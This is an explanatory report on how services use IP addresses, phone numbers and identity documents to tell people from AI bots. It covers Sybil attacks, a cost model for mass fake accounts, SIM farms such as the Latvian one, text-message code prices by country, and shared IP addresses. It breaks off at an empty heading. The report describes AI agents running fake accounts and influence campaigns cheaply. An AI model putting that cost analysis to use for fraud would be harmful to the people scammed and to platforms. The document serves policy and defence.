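# Can IP addresses, phone numbers and identity documents still tell people from AI bots?

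## How services borrow identity checks, and what makes a credential hard to fake

Websites, banks and public agencies use online identity checks to decide whether a new account belongs to a real person, and sometimes to one particular person. A bank has a legal duty to know its customers, a benefits office should pay each claimant once, and a review site is unreliable if one shopkeeper can write all the reviews. These checks have become harder to run as automated traffic has grown. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, cites a count that put such traffic at more than 53% of all web traffic in 2025. AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help) can now fill in the sign-up form and run the account afterwards.

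Very few services check new users themselves. Most ask for a credential, which here means anything a user presents as evidence of who or what they are, and trust that the issuer, the body that provided it, did some checking. For example, telecom companies issue phone numbers and states issue identity cards. Accepting a credential as proof instead of checking the person directly is outsourced verification, and the bank or website that does this is the relying service.

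### One sign-up, three issuers

Suppose a woman opens an account with a payment app. The app checks that her IP address, the number other computers use to send her data, belongs to a home internet provider and not a data centre. It texts her a one-time code, which she types back in to show that she can receive messages at her number. Then she photographs her passport and takes a selfie, and software compares the two faces, a step called a face match. The checks take a few minutes, and nobody at the company meets her. The company relies on identifiers that her internet provider, phone carrier and government issued for other purposes.

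IP addresses reach users through a chain of organizations. At the top is ICANN, a non-profit corporation formed in 1998 that coordinates the internet's names and numbers. *The Internet Numbers Registry System* (Housley, Curran and colleagues, 2013) explains that five regional registries below ICANN pass addresses to local registries, typically internet providers, which serve customers. The system's three stated goals are to manage a finite pool of addresses, to hand them out in blocks that make routing easier, and to keep an accurate register so that no two parties hold the same address at once. The goals do not include identifying the person who uses an address.

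Her phone number came from a telecom company, which connects calls and bills for them. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, sets the worldwide format for phone numbers. ITU's *The International Public Telecommunication Numbering Plan* (1997) defines a number as a string of digits that uniquely indicates a "public network termination point", the place where a call should end up, and says numbering plans are used for identification, routing and charging. In that scheme, a subscriber is a line to connect and bill. The 2026 edition includes a category of numbers for connected machines, which have no human subscriber.

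Only the passport is meant to establish who somebody is, and it was meant for border crossings, where an officer could hold the booklet and look at the traveller. The passport office relies in turn on a civil registry, the state office that records births, deaths and marriages.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which federal agencies follow, set rules for borrowing identity checks. They rank evidence of identity as fair, strong or superior. Fair evidence must be difficult to reproduce and come from an issuer that can reasonably be expected to have confirmed the holder's identity by formal procedures. A phone account can qualify as fair. Strong evidence also needs a photo or other biometric and an issuer under regular public oversight. For superior evidence, there must also be a digital signature, and staff must have attended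 the holder's enrolment.

Under NIST's guidelines, a phone account can serve as identity evidence if it is in the customer's name and the service confirms it with the operator or another trusted source. Most websites that text a code check much less. They send the code to whatever number the user typed, and learn only that a person or program can read messages sent there. An IP address cannot qualify as identity evidence under the guidelines because it carries no name, but NIST wants services to check it for warning signs, such as being on a blocklist.

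A bare number is still useful because it is somewhat difficult to get many of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, notes that limits on multiple accounts often rely on state documents, phone numbers or card numbers. These credentials are useful because someone else has already checked the holder's identity and because they are hard to collect in bulk.

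### Four questions in one form

The app's checks combine four separate questions: whether the user is human, whether the service has already counted them, who they are, and whether they are present and acting now.

A bank needs to know its customers' names, while a petition site has to count each signer once and should not learn their names. In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* (2026), DiResta similarly distinguishes digital ID, which establishes which legally recognised person someone is, from the personhood credentials that she and others proposed in 2024, which show only that a real and unique person exists.

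The question about presence is easy to overlook because, until recently, an account's holder nearly always wrote its messages. DiResta describes a group chat in which one member had given an AI agent access to his WhatsApp. The agent replied in a thread on his behalf, in a style unlike his, and said it was a bot when people asked. The account was genuine and everyone in the group knew whose it was, but he hadn't written the replies.

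With honest issuers and no attacker about, each credential can answer this much at best:

| Credential | Is this a human? | Not already counted? | Which person? | Present and acting now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | No | Weakly: it marks a connection, which many people may share | No, though the provider may know who pays | No, only that traffic passed through that connection |
| One-time code to a phone | No, since software can read it | Weakly: each extra number costs something | Only if the telecom company registered the buyer and confirms the name | Only that someone or something could read the message |
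| Identity document alone | A human stood behind it when the state issued it | Yes, within one state and one type of document | Yes | No |
| Document with a face match and a liveness check | Yes, during the check | Yes, within the same limits | Yes | Yes, during the check |

Even the bottom row has weaknesses. A person with two nationalities can hold two passports and count twice. A liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, establishes presence only while the camera is on. An hour later, a buyer or an AI agent may be using the account. As for the top row, sites treated one IP address as one user for most of the web's history, as Porcelli recalls. People who share an address, above all users of the anonymity network Tor, have faced extra challenges as a result.

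Mukherjee, Schmitt and two colleagues (2023) similarly divide the problem into sentience (a real human), uniqueness (nobody sharing or faking credentials) and location (physically where the user claims to be). They argue that no fully decentralised system can verify all three at once. They also note that research on remote presence nearly always treats the device as a stand-in for its owner, which leaves room for spoofing. Their proof is only a sketch, and they concede that the human elements may make a full one difficult, so their claim is probably better treated as a plausible conjecture. There is an older and firmer result on uniqueness alone.

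### Why counting people takes an authority

In 2002 John Douceur of Microsoft Research asked what a computer can learn about strangers on a network when nobody vouches for them. His paper, *The Sybil Attack*, named the trick of one party posing as many separate users. He had in mind peer-to-peer systems, which keep copies of data on several machines for safety. The copies give no protection if all the machines belong to the same attacker.

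Douceur reasons that two strangers can prove directly that they are two only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. So the computer sets a task, such as a heavy calculation, and accepts whoever completes it in time. The task has to be light enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can do it ρ times over and present ρ identities. If the weakest honest user has an old phone and the attacker has a thousand times its computing power, the attacker gets a thousand identities.

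That favorable case requires everyone to take the test at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can pass, free the machine, and pass again under another name as many times as they like. Storage tests are a partial exception because the tester can repeatedly ask to see the data it told each participant to keep. But these tests take up most of the disk space that participants need for their real work.

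Letting accepted users vouch for newcomers does not make the scheme secure. If q accepted users must vouch for a newcomer, an attacker who gets q false identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. And if honest users run their tests at different times, even the weakest attacker can go from one group of q users to the next and get a new identity from each. With 10,000 honest users and q = 100, the attacker can get 100 identities this way.

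Without a central authority, one party can always pose as many, except under assumptions that Douceur calls unrealistic: everyone has nearly equal resources, all identities are tested at the same time, and each identity needs more participants to vouch for it than there are bad participants. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to tell people from programs, have the same weakness. They rely on human attention being scarce, but one worker can solve many puzzles. By 2010, Porcelli notes, a market resold that labour for as little as a dollar per thousand puzzles, and programs now solve them too.

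CFS, a cooperative file store of Douceur's day, identified each machine partly by its IP address, which made it harder for one machine to pose as many. Douceur argued that such systems still depend on a central authority because they "implicitly rely on the authority of a trusted agency", in this case ICANN.

He also warned that changes made for unrelated reasons can undo this kind of borrowing. His example was IPv6, the newer and far larger address system, where a proposal to let devices vary their own addresses to protect people from tracking removed much of the central allocation that CFS depended on.

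What the issuer promises also differs from what the relying service needs. Douceur's result makes an authority necessary, but not every authority is sufficient. The internet registries guarantee that two parties never hold the same address at once, while a service that counts addresses needs a guarantee that one party never holds many. No registry offers that. Telecom companies don't offer it for phone numbers either, and will generally sell a customer a second line.

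### What an attack costs

What fills the gap is scarcity, the property of a credential that one party cannot cheaply obtain many of them. This turns security into a matter of prices, and a small formula covers most of it. An attack pays when

c/s + m < v

where c is the price of one attempt to open an account, s the chance that the attempt works, m the cost of running the account afterwards and v what the account earns. The division is there because an attempt that works with chance s takes on average 1/s tries to produce one account, which makes c/s the price of an account that actually opens. The formula treats every try as equally expensive. That flatters the attacker a little: a researcher quoted in University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) mentions that a failed registration can get the IP address behind it banned.

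Take c = $0.30, since throwaway numbers typically cost less than that according to Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). Let s = 0.5 and v = $3. These two values, and the two values of m below, are round figures for illustration. An open account then costs $0.60. If a person is paid $5 to write its posts and answer its messages (m = $5), the total is $5.60 and the attacker loses $2.60 per account. If an AI system does the same work for $0.10 (m = $0.10), the total is $0.70 and the attacker makes $2.30. The phone number costs $0.30 in both cases. It was only part of the barrier, and most of the rest was the cost of paid labour.

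The AI-run attack would become unprofitable if either the cost of an attempt rose to $1.45, nearly five times the original, or the success rate fell to about 10%. Actual success rates vary a lot. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large supplier and over 90% with another. At $0.30 per attempt, each verified account would cost $1.43 with the first supplier and $0.33 with the second, and in this example the cost of running the account still determines whether the attack is profitable.

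The idea that upkeep deters fake accounts dates back to at least 2009. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009), a study of online communities that pay for favours in their own tokens, found that if extra identities are free, the best strategy is to create as many as possible. The paper treated some overhead in "creating and maintaining" each one as likely, and its model suggested that a modest amount would often be enough to stop people. That was reasonable at the time, but maintaining an account is mostly reading and writing, which language models can now do cheaply.

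AI can also change the other terms. It raises s when a generated face or document passes a check that a cruder fake would have failed, which matters most when each attempt is expensive. To use invented figures again, if a forged document costs $20 and passes one time in twenty, each account costs $400; if it passes half the time, each costs $40. AI lowers c when it produces the forgery, and DiResta reports that generative models can make photorealistic identity documents for sites that ask for an upload.

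Making credentials more expensive could hinder attackers who need thousands of accounts, because they have to pay for each one while an honest user pays once. Porcelli objects that a phone number costs an attacker the same as it costs a user. That is true for a single account, and it limits how expensive a service can make a credential, because newcomers with little money, Douceur's weakest participants, have to pay as well.

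Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) show in *Identity Amortization* that an attacker can often use one phone number for several accounts, which spreads its price over all of them. Using prices from 2013 and 2014 for phone-verified Google accounts, and assuming five accounts per SIM card, they calculate that counting one number per account overstates the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. The prices are old, and they present the calculation as a test of their method, not a measurement of attacks today.

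A price rise can even hurt honest users instead of attackers. In one version of the model, the honest user buys a single verification code while the attacker buys SIM cards, so a one-cent rise in the price of codes costs the honest user a cent and the attacker nothing. Capping each number at three accounts works better in that case, because it removes the attacker's saving without changing the price of a single account. The cap does inconvenience people who have good reasons to keep several accounts on one phone, and the model doesn't account for that.

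Volunteers run Tor's servers, called relays, and the network limits how many relays may share one IP address, to make it expensive for anyone to run a large part of the system. In 2023 Tor raised the limit from two to four and then to eight, because the older kind of address had become so scarce that the limit was a nuisance to honest volunteers. This also made attacks cheaper. Maleki and colleagues calculate that an attacker who wanted a quarter of the relays that keep Tor's directory of hidden services needed 938 relays. The higher limit cut the number of addresses required for this from 469 to 118, and the modelled cost by between 8% and 72%, depending on how much an address costs compared with running a relay. Maleki and colleagues have no evidence that anyone took advantage of the change.

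### Forging, stealing and renting

An attacker can get c down by forging a credential, by stealing one or by renting one, and it matters which.

NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations*, a chapter of the same guidelines, lists the dangers to identity checks with an example of each. Some are forgeries, such as a fake driver's licence or the papers of a "synthetic" person who does not exist. Others are thefts, such as a stolen passport or, in effect, identity papers sent to a supposed employer who turns out to be a fraudster. One entry combines the two methods, using a deepfake video (a video made or altered by AI to pass as a real person) to impersonate the owner of a stolen licence. NIST treats AI as a tool with which attackers carry out or scale up the threats already on the list, rather than as a separate threat. This fits the formula, in which AI changes the size of the terms but adds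 no new ones.

In renting, the owner of a genuine credential lets someone else use it for money or some other benefit, sometimes without understanding what they have agreed to. NIST's table has no separate entry for renting, but one of the adversaries Porcelli considers is a person who sells the use of their own proofs.

Forged, stolen and rented credentials call for different defences. A query to the issuer can expose a forged document, because no record matches it. A stolen document passes the same query because it is real, and the theft usually ends when the owner notices and complains or the thief fails a face match. A rented credential also passes, but its owner rented it out willingly, so has no wish to complain and may even take the selfie. A service can then do little except limit how much each credential allows, or watch how the account behaves later.

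Which methods work depends on the credential. Nobody can usefully forge a phone number, because the code goes wherever the telephone network routes it, and an attacker who makes up a number never sees the text. Inventing an IP address fails for a similar reason, since a website sends its replies to the address it sees and the visitor never gets the answer needed to finish signing up. The attacker therefore has to steal or rent a real number or address, and AI does little to make that cheaper. An identity document that a service sees only as a picture can be forged as well as stolen or rented, and AI can generate the picture.

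## Phone numbers: a European SIM farm and the price of a text-message code

Attackers rent real phone numbers because they can't usefully forge them, and the rental business has grown very large. In October 2025, Latvian police shut down one supplier whose numbers, investigators estimated, had been used to open about 49 million online accounts.

### What a texted code proves

Checking a phone number by text takes a few seconds. The service generates a short random code, stores it with the unfinished account and an expiry time, and sends it to the number the user typed. The phone network looks up which SIM card is currently assigned to that number and delivers the text to whatever device the card is in. A SIM card is the small chip an operator gives each subscriber, and it holds a secret key that identifies it to the network. The user copies the code into the sign-up page, and the service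 opens the account if the code matches the stored one.

According to Reuters, platforms use these texts to make sure each account is connected to a genuine phone. The University of Cambridge says the texts are also supposed to confirm that a human is signing up. A matching code shows only that whoever is signing up could read a message sent to a particular SIM card within the last few minutes. The platform can't tell whether that card is in the user's pocket or in a rack in another country.

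One way to abuse this is to steal somebody's number. In a SIM swap, a fraudster tricks or bribes someone at the victim's phone company into moving the number to a SIM card the fraudster holds. The victim's phone loses its connection, and the codes for their bank account arrive on the fraudster's phone. Each swap takes work on one victim, so it suits someone who wants to empty a bank account but is a poor way to open ten thousand new accounts, for which any number will do.

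People who want accounts in bulk rent phone numbers from a SIM farm, which is equipment that runs many SIM cards at once. The farm is built from SIM boxes, devices that each hold many cards and connect them to a computer. When a customer signs up for an account, the website texts a code to one of the cards, and software forwards it to the customer. The number and the card are both real, and the network delivers the code to the correct card.

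Some vendors use virtual numbers, which have no ordinary SIM card behind them and which communications companies sell to businesses by the thousand. They are cheap, but Anton Dek, who co-led the University of Cambridge's study of this market, says they often carry data identifying the company that supplied them, and many platforms now refuse them. A physical SIM card from an ordinary operator is much harder to tell from a normal customer's, and blocking all of that operator's numbers would also lock out its real subscribers.

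Not every service checks whether a phone number is virtual. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a test of age checks on adult websites in Europe, found that one of 15 operators accepted a text-message code as proof of age. That operator did not notice that the researchers were using a virtual number, and it let them reuse the number for a new proof of age a few minutes later, even when they started the process from a different country.

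### Operation SIMCARTEL

The Latvian business presented itself as legitimate. It rented out phone numbers from more than 80 countries that let customers register anonymously with more than 160 online services, according to the State Police of Latvia's *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel”* (2025). On 10 October 2025, after a joint investigation with Austria and Estonia, officers seized 1,200 SIM boxes running 40,000 cards, five servers and the two websites that sold the service.

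Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reports seven arrests. Five are Latvians suspected of involvement in the service, and Estonia was already investigating the other two for offences including extortion and arson. The Latvian police noted that all suspects are innocent until proven guilty.

Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, also describes what customers did with the numbers. Some messaged parents on WhatsApp, pretending to be a son or daughter who had a new number because of an emergency and needed money at once. Others posed as buyers on second-hand sites and sent sellers links to fake pages that collected their bank details. Callers pretended to be police officers, mainly to Russian-speaking victims, and then someone with forged police identification came to collect the cash. Besides using the rented numbers to open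 accounts, customers listed them as contact details on fake shops and fake bank websites to make the sites look respectable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Criminal SIM Card Supply Network Busted by Europol* adds migrant smuggling and the distribution of child sexual abuse material to these crimes.

Investigators have linked the service to about 1,700 fraud cases in Austria, with losses of at least €4.5 million, and at least 1,500 in Latvia, with losses of about €420,000. Those losses average about ten cents for each of the 49 million accounts. The true losses are probably much higher, since these figures cover victims in only two countries and the phone numbers came from more than 80. But for many of the accounts, ten cents would barely have covered the price of the code. Either most of the harm is still uncounted, or most of the accounts were used to make money in other ways, such as selling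 likes and followers.

Dividing the 49 million accounts by the 40,000 active cards gives roughly 1,200 accounts per card. This is an upper bound, because the accounts built up over the whole life of the service, while the cards are only those in use at the time of the raid. The farm had presumably thrown many others away. CyberScoop's *Europol dismantles cybercrime network linked to $5.8M in financial losses* reports that police also seized hundreds of thousands of other cards. If the farm had already used those, the ratio would be far lower. Commsrisk says they had not been activated, in which case they were probably stock for later.

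A rough calculation also suggests that 1,200 accounts per card is too high. If each number had opened one account at each of 160 services, the farm would have needed about 306,000 numbers to reach 49 million accounts. So the farm either went through several times as many cards as the police found running, or used the same number repeatedly at the same service.

One SIM card serves many customers, which matters more than the exact ratio. Dek says that a single SIM can work for hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the card's price by selling codes for popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit by selling the same number for dozens of less popular ones. If a card costs an assumed €5 and opens one account at each of 160 services, it costs about three cents per account.

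The cap on accounts per number that Maleki and colleagues favour does not prevent this kind of sharing, which they leave for future work. A cap at Facebook does not limit the accounts that the same card can open at Uber. Even if every service allowed only one account per number, a single card could still open accounts at hundreds of services.

The Latvian farm wasn't unusual. In the same month, Lithuanian police found nearly 200 SIM boxes and about 75,000 cards in Vilnius and arrested two people. Vilnius County Police's *Vilnius Criminal Police Operation Strikes SIM Box Network* says the suspects allegedly travelled around Europe buying cards in bulk, and that the cards were probably used for fraud calls and for fake accounts on platforms such as PayPal, Google and WhatsApp. A month earlier, the US Secret Service disrupted a network of more than 100,000 cards around New York, according to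 CyberScoop.

In Vilnius, a tip from the telecoms regulator started the investigation, and police then noticed unusually heavy use of prepaid cards around certain phone masts. A phone operator is much better placed to find a SIM farm than a website that sends a code, because the operator can detect thousands of cards in the same building, while the website has only one ordinary number to check. However, the fake accounts are mainly a problem for others, not for the operator.

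### What a code costs

Since 2024, anyone has been able to look up what these codes sell for. In *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Science, 2025), Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues built the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which records the daily price of text-message verifications in 197 countries and for more than 500 platforms. According to the index's *Methodology*, the team found 17 vendors, looked closely at the ten with the most web traffic, and preferred those that publish both their prices and their stock. The index uses data from four vendors at a time. Its averages give more weight to offers with more stock, so a vendor with a handful of overpriced codes has little effect.

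These are asking prices, and the index doesn't record sales. The team also suspects that some vendors it reviewed resell others' numbers. Still, the differences between countries are too large for these problems to explain. The table gives the average prices from July 2024 to July 2025 and applies the cost model to them. An attack pays if c/s + m < v. The success rate s is 0.9, close to what the Cambridge team achieved with the better of two large vendors. As before, the account earns an invented $3 (v), and running it (m) costs $5 if a person does the work and $0.10 if an AI system does.

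| Country of the number | Average price of a code | Price per account that opens | Profit or loss, run by a person | Profit or loss, run by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $5.48 | −$7.48 | −$2.58 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3.60 | −$5.60 | −$0.70 |
| United States | $0.26 | $0.29 | −$2.29 | +$2.61 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $0.11 | −$2.11 | +$2.79 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $0.09 | −$2.09 | +$2.81 |

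With these figures, an attacker who pays people to run the accounts loses money in all five countries. An attacker who uses AI makes money in the three countries where codes are cheap but loses it in the other two. This result depends on the value of an account, which is invented. At $6 per account, Japanese numbers would be profitable too.

The researchers attribute much of the gap between the two vendors' success rates to virtual numbers. Even at the worse vendor's 21% success rate, an American account costs $1.24 and the AI-run attack still makes $1.66. Blocking virtual numbers is worth doing, but in this example it doesn't make the attack unprofitable.

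Prices also vary by platform, even though the same SIM card can receive a code from any of them. Worldwide, a code cost $0.08 on average for Meta, Grindr or Shopify, $0.10 for X or Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok or LinkedIn, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. The gap was wider for American numbers. Reuters found that a WhatsApp code cost about $3, nearly forty times the $0.08 price of a code for X.

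Demand explains some of this. But Jon Roozenbeek, who led the study with Dek, told Reuters that codes for messaging apps may also cost more because the apps vet new accounts more strictly, and WhatsApp said it screens users with "technical and behavioral signals" in addition to the number. If Roozenbeek is right, WhatsApp's own checks account for much of the price of a WhatsApp code. The phone number itself, which comes from a telecom company, is worth only a few cents.

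The team also looked at prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. The average price rose by 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices on platforms like Facebook and Instagram. They attribute the difference to the fact that Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so anyone who wants to pass as a local voter needs a local number. A Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most readers noticing. The explanation fits the price pattern well, but the researchers infer political buyers from the timing and cannot see who bought the codes. Some buyers could be ordinary scammers, who may also find election season a good time to message strangers.

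### What AI changed

Text-message codes were cheap long before language models could hold a conversation. Maleki and colleagues use prices from 2013 and 2014, when a code for a Google account cost 14 cents and a finished account with a verified phone number cost 8.5 cents. In an early study of the market, researchers at NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, were struck by how openly companies sold fake accounts and the phone verifications for them. An American code cost 26 cents in 2025, so if anything the price has gone up.

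The frauds in the Latvian case do not depend on AI either. Neither the Latvian police nor Eurojust mentions it, and a message from a "daughter" with a new phone number takes little skill to write. Cheap SIM cards had already broken the text-message check without AI.

The stronger argument for AI's importance is that it makes accounts cheaper to use once they are open. In a 2022 price list cited in the index, €10 bought 90,000 fake views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. A like and a comment both need an account, yet a comment cost fifty times as much. Most of the difference was probably the labour of writing something that fitted the conversation, which AI has made cheap.

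Roozenbeek says that a sophisticated bot can run an influence campaign through hundreds of fake accounts, and that generative AI lets bots adapt their messages to the accounts they are talking to. A fake account opened with a phone number used to be good for pressing "like", but it can now argue with people. The Cambridge team cites a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations.

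So AI has changed c, the price of an attempt, very little, but it has greatly changed m, the cost of running the account. Its effect may therefore never show up in the index, because a farm can meet growing demand for codes by plugging in more cards, without raising the price. The growth would show in the number of accounts instead. Testing that would require comparable counts from before and after language models arrived, but the index began only in July 2024.

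### Making numbers scarce again

Governments could try to make phone numbers more expensive, and Japan and Australia seem to show that this is possible. The University of Cambridge attributes the high prices there to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID, although a comparison of a few countries cannot separate the effects of the two. Japan and Australia are also the only places in the table above where the AI-run attack loses money.

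But attackers can buy codes in other countries. Japan's strict rules make a Japanese WhatsApp account expensive, which protects Japanese users from strangers with local numbers. The rules do little for Japanese Facebook users, because a fake Facebook account can come from whichever country sells the cheapest code. The Cambridge team suggests that platforms label each account with its country of origin, as X has begun to do. Labels would give social media some of the protection that visible numbers give messaging apps, but the team admits that many vendors already sell ways around them.

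The United Kingdom, where codes are among the cheapest in the index, has targeted the equipment. The Home Office's assessment of the plan, *HO IA 1010 Measures Impacting on Business*, describes two new offences, supplying a SIM farm and possessing one, with exceptions for people who have a good reason or have carried out adequate due diligence. The maximum penalty in England and Wales is an unlimited fine. *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks* (Jackson, 2026) defines SIM farms as devices that can use five or more SIM cards, at once or interchangeably. Such devices have honest uses, and the Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026) gives police and the public guidance on them.

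The government announced the ban in April 2025, but the act containing it did not become law until 29 April 2026 (DWF, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026), and the ban took effect six months later. At the start of November, the operator VodafoneThree and the police announced eight arrests, the seizure of SIM farm equipment and the recovery of more than a million stolen card details. A senior official at the National Crime Agency said that SIM farms let criminals create "huge numbers of fake online accounts" with minimal effort (Baldock, *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms*, 2026).

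Those arrests are good news, but they are little evidence of the ban's effect. They came from a new arrangement in which the operator reports its suspicions to the police, and the announcement merely coincided with the new law. The prices published in Science stop in July 2025, fifteen months before the ban began, so they cannot show whether British numbers have become more expensive. The effect may well be modest, because a British SIM card can be used in a box outside Britain, where the ban does not apply. The Latvian farm rented out numbers from more than 80 countries, and the Vilnius suspects allegedly bought their cards abroad and brought them home.

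Britain's telecoms regulator, Ofcom, has also told operators to put volume limits on pay-as-you-go SIM cards to stop mass scam texts, according to Mobile News' *Ofcom orders tougher anti-scam measures for UK mobile operators* (July 2026). The limits are unlikely to affect cards used for receiving codes, because those cards send hardly any messages.

The result was clearer in Russia, where a law banned people from registering accounts for third parties and vendors had suspended sales of codes for Russian numbers by September 2025. They kept selling other countries' numbers, some of them from inside Russia. In August 2026 Russia was also moving to end private individuals' access to SIM boxes, according to BFM.ru's *Физлицам закроют доступ к сим-боксам*. Russia's experience suggests that a determined government can stop sales of its own country's numbers without ending the wider trade.

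Another approach is to limit how many numbers one person can have. *New SIM rules come into effect that blocks excess mobile connections* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that since 24 August 2026 Indian operators have had to refuse new lines to anyone who already holds nine, or six in some regions. The government gave them until 30 November to move to real-time checks. Services that rely on phone numbers need an issuer that stops one party from collecting many of them, and this rule comes closer to that than anything else here. With a limit of nine, a farm with 40,000 Indian cards would need about 4,400 registered owners. It could still find them by paying people for the use of their names or by stealing identities, so the limit depends on how well the operator knows who is buying the card.

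South Korea has tried to improve that knowledge by introducing face checks on 6 July 2026 for people who open a new mobile line or move their number to another operator. Park (2026), in *휴대폰 안면인증 6일 시행…모바일신분증 대체로 혼란 최소화*, reports that the checks are meant to stop phones being registered in other people's names and apply to all operators, in shops and online. Checking faces during number transfers could also make it harder to take over a victim's number, because a thief would have to pass as its owner.

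Exceptions weaken the rule. After the privacy and human rights commissions called for a real alternative to biometrics, the government let customers use its mobile ID instead, or a residence certificate issued the same day if they have no smartphone. It planned to introduce a system for detecting forged certificates in September, two months after operators began accepting the certificates. Until October, an operator could also open a line for someone who failed the face check if it kept a record.

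On the first day, a seller at a Seoul electronics market said that only one of his 31 customers had used the face check (Seo, 2026, *판매점 5곳 중 1곳...휴대전화 안면인증기 도입 저조*). Another put the recognition rate below 10%, and only one of the five shops Seo visited had a face-check device. This evidence comes from one market on one day, and the sellers lose sales when sign-up is slow. But if most customers choose mobile ID, the strength of the system depends far more on that ID than on the face check.

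Phone numbers are used to verify identity, but getting a number can itself depend on an identity check. Yoon (2026) explains in *Getting a mobile plan in Korea* that Koreans often use their mobile number to prove who they are to banking apps, delivery platforms and government websites. The bank trusts the number because the operator checked the customer. But when a customer signs up online, the operator may check only a document and a face through a camera, using software that can be fooled. A fraudster who gets through gets a genuine phone line in someone else's name, and the bank cannot see how weak the original check was. If the bank also asks for a selfie, it may believe it has two independent pieces of evidence when both depend on the same kind of face check.

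## IP addresses: networks that rent out home internet connections

Few people know their IP address, but their browser sends it with every request, so a website can check it before they type anything. The check costs almost nothing, and users don't notice it. They also often don't notice when someone else starts using their address.

### From the global pool to a household

When a family in Lyon signs up for broadband, their French internet provider lends their router an IP address. The provider got that address from the European regional registry, which got it from ICANN's global pool. Public records usually show only the provider. Only the provider can tell which customer had the address at a particular moment, and it doesn't normally share that with websites.

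IPv4 addresses, the older kind, have 32 binary digits, so there are only about 4.3 billion of them. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, explain that the regional registries had used up their unassigned addresses by the early 2010s, and that the largest blocks had gone to organisations in North America and Europe decades earlier. A network that needs more addresses now has to buy or lease them. Degen, Du and colleagues (2025) point out that leasing also helps attackers, who can switch to new addresses once their old ones are blocklisted.

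A website that gets a visit from Lyon receives only the IP address and has to work out the rest. Commercial databases give a location, but they are much more reliable for countries than for towns. Other databases sort networks into home providers, data centres, businesses and universities, and blocklists record addresses that have sent spam or attacks. The site's own logs show how many accounts have come from the same address. An IP address from a French home provider, with no record of abuse and no earlier sign-ups, looks like it belongs to a new French customer, but the provider hasn't confirmed this.

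### Why an address was never one person

*On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, by Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues, compares an IP address to a street address, which has to be public for deliveries to arrive but doesn't show how many people live or work there.

The family in Lyon already shares one public IP address. Their router gives each phone and laptop a private address, puts the public address on everything that leaves the house, and records which device should get each reply. Internet providers that are short of addresses use a similar method, called carrier-grade network address translation, to share one address among hundreds or thousands of customers. Customers don't choose this and usually don't know about it.

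Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, measured how common address sharing is, using the logs of a company that delivers web content from more than 350,000 servers. One household's traffic is irregular, but the combined traffic of many households rises and falls smoothly each day. The researchers counted an address as massively shared if a 24-hour cycle dominated its traffic and the sum of three simple waves closely matched the hourly pattern. To estimate how many subscribers an address needs to pass this test, they combined the traffic of addresses that each served a single subscriber. The combined traffic passed after 45 to 160 addresses, depending on the network.

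In one week of July 2025, 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses were massively shared, but they carried 41% of IPv4 traffic. They carried 29% of the traffic in Europe, 32% in North America, and more than half in Asia and Africa. In Somalia, they carried 97%.

Hsu and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to some countries coming online late and receiving few addresses. Habib and colleagues tested a similar idea and found almost no correlation between the number of addresses per person in a country and how concentrated its traffic was. The two results may be compatible, because concentration measures how unevenly people are spread over addresses. A country where a thousand people share every address would score as low as a country where nobody shares an address.

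One person can also have many addresses. Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues tracked about 15,700 small measuring devices, mostly in Europe and North America, for 16 months (*Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, 2020). Most kept the same address throughout, but about 4% got a new one roughly every day.

The newer system, IPv6, removes the shortage but makes counting harder. Its addresses have 128 binary digits, and a provider typically gives each home a block of 2⁶⁴ of them, 4.3 billion times as many as the whole IPv4 internet has. The changing addresses that Douceur warned about are also now normal, because computers and phones by default switch to a new IPv6 address after at most 24 hours. A website that allows one account per IPv6 address therefore doesn't effectively limit how many accounts a home can open, so it has to count whole blocks instead.

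### Innocent users on blocked addresses

When a site blocks a shared address, it blocks everyone who uses it. Ramanathan and colleagues checked 151 public blocklists for addresses that several people used, at once or in turn. About 60% of the lists contained at least one address that several people used at once, and 53% contained at least one from a range where addresses are reassigned daily. A listing could affect up to 78 legitimate users and last up to 44 days.

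The real effects were probably larger. The researchers could count only people who were using BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, at the same time. They also could not have seen a listing last longer than 44 days, the length of their longer observation period.

Giotsas and Fayed of Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for about a fifth of all websites, compared addresses that internet providers share among customers with addresses that have a single subscriber. Cloudflare's software labelled a median of 4.8% of requests from shared addresses as automated, and 4.7% from the others. But website owners' rules slowed or blocked visitors from shared addresses three times as often. A limit of five sign-ups a day per address is generous for one household, but it would turn away nearly everyone in a town that shares one address.

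Providers have trouble correcting this. In *Sudden surge in CGNAT blacklisting*, Miller (2025) told other network operators that he had put 256 customers behind each address in his early networks. He had published the locations of his addresses and explained the sharing to a company that scores addresses for fraud risk. The blacklisting surged anyway, and he wondered whether the company had reset its database.

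### How a home connection is rented out

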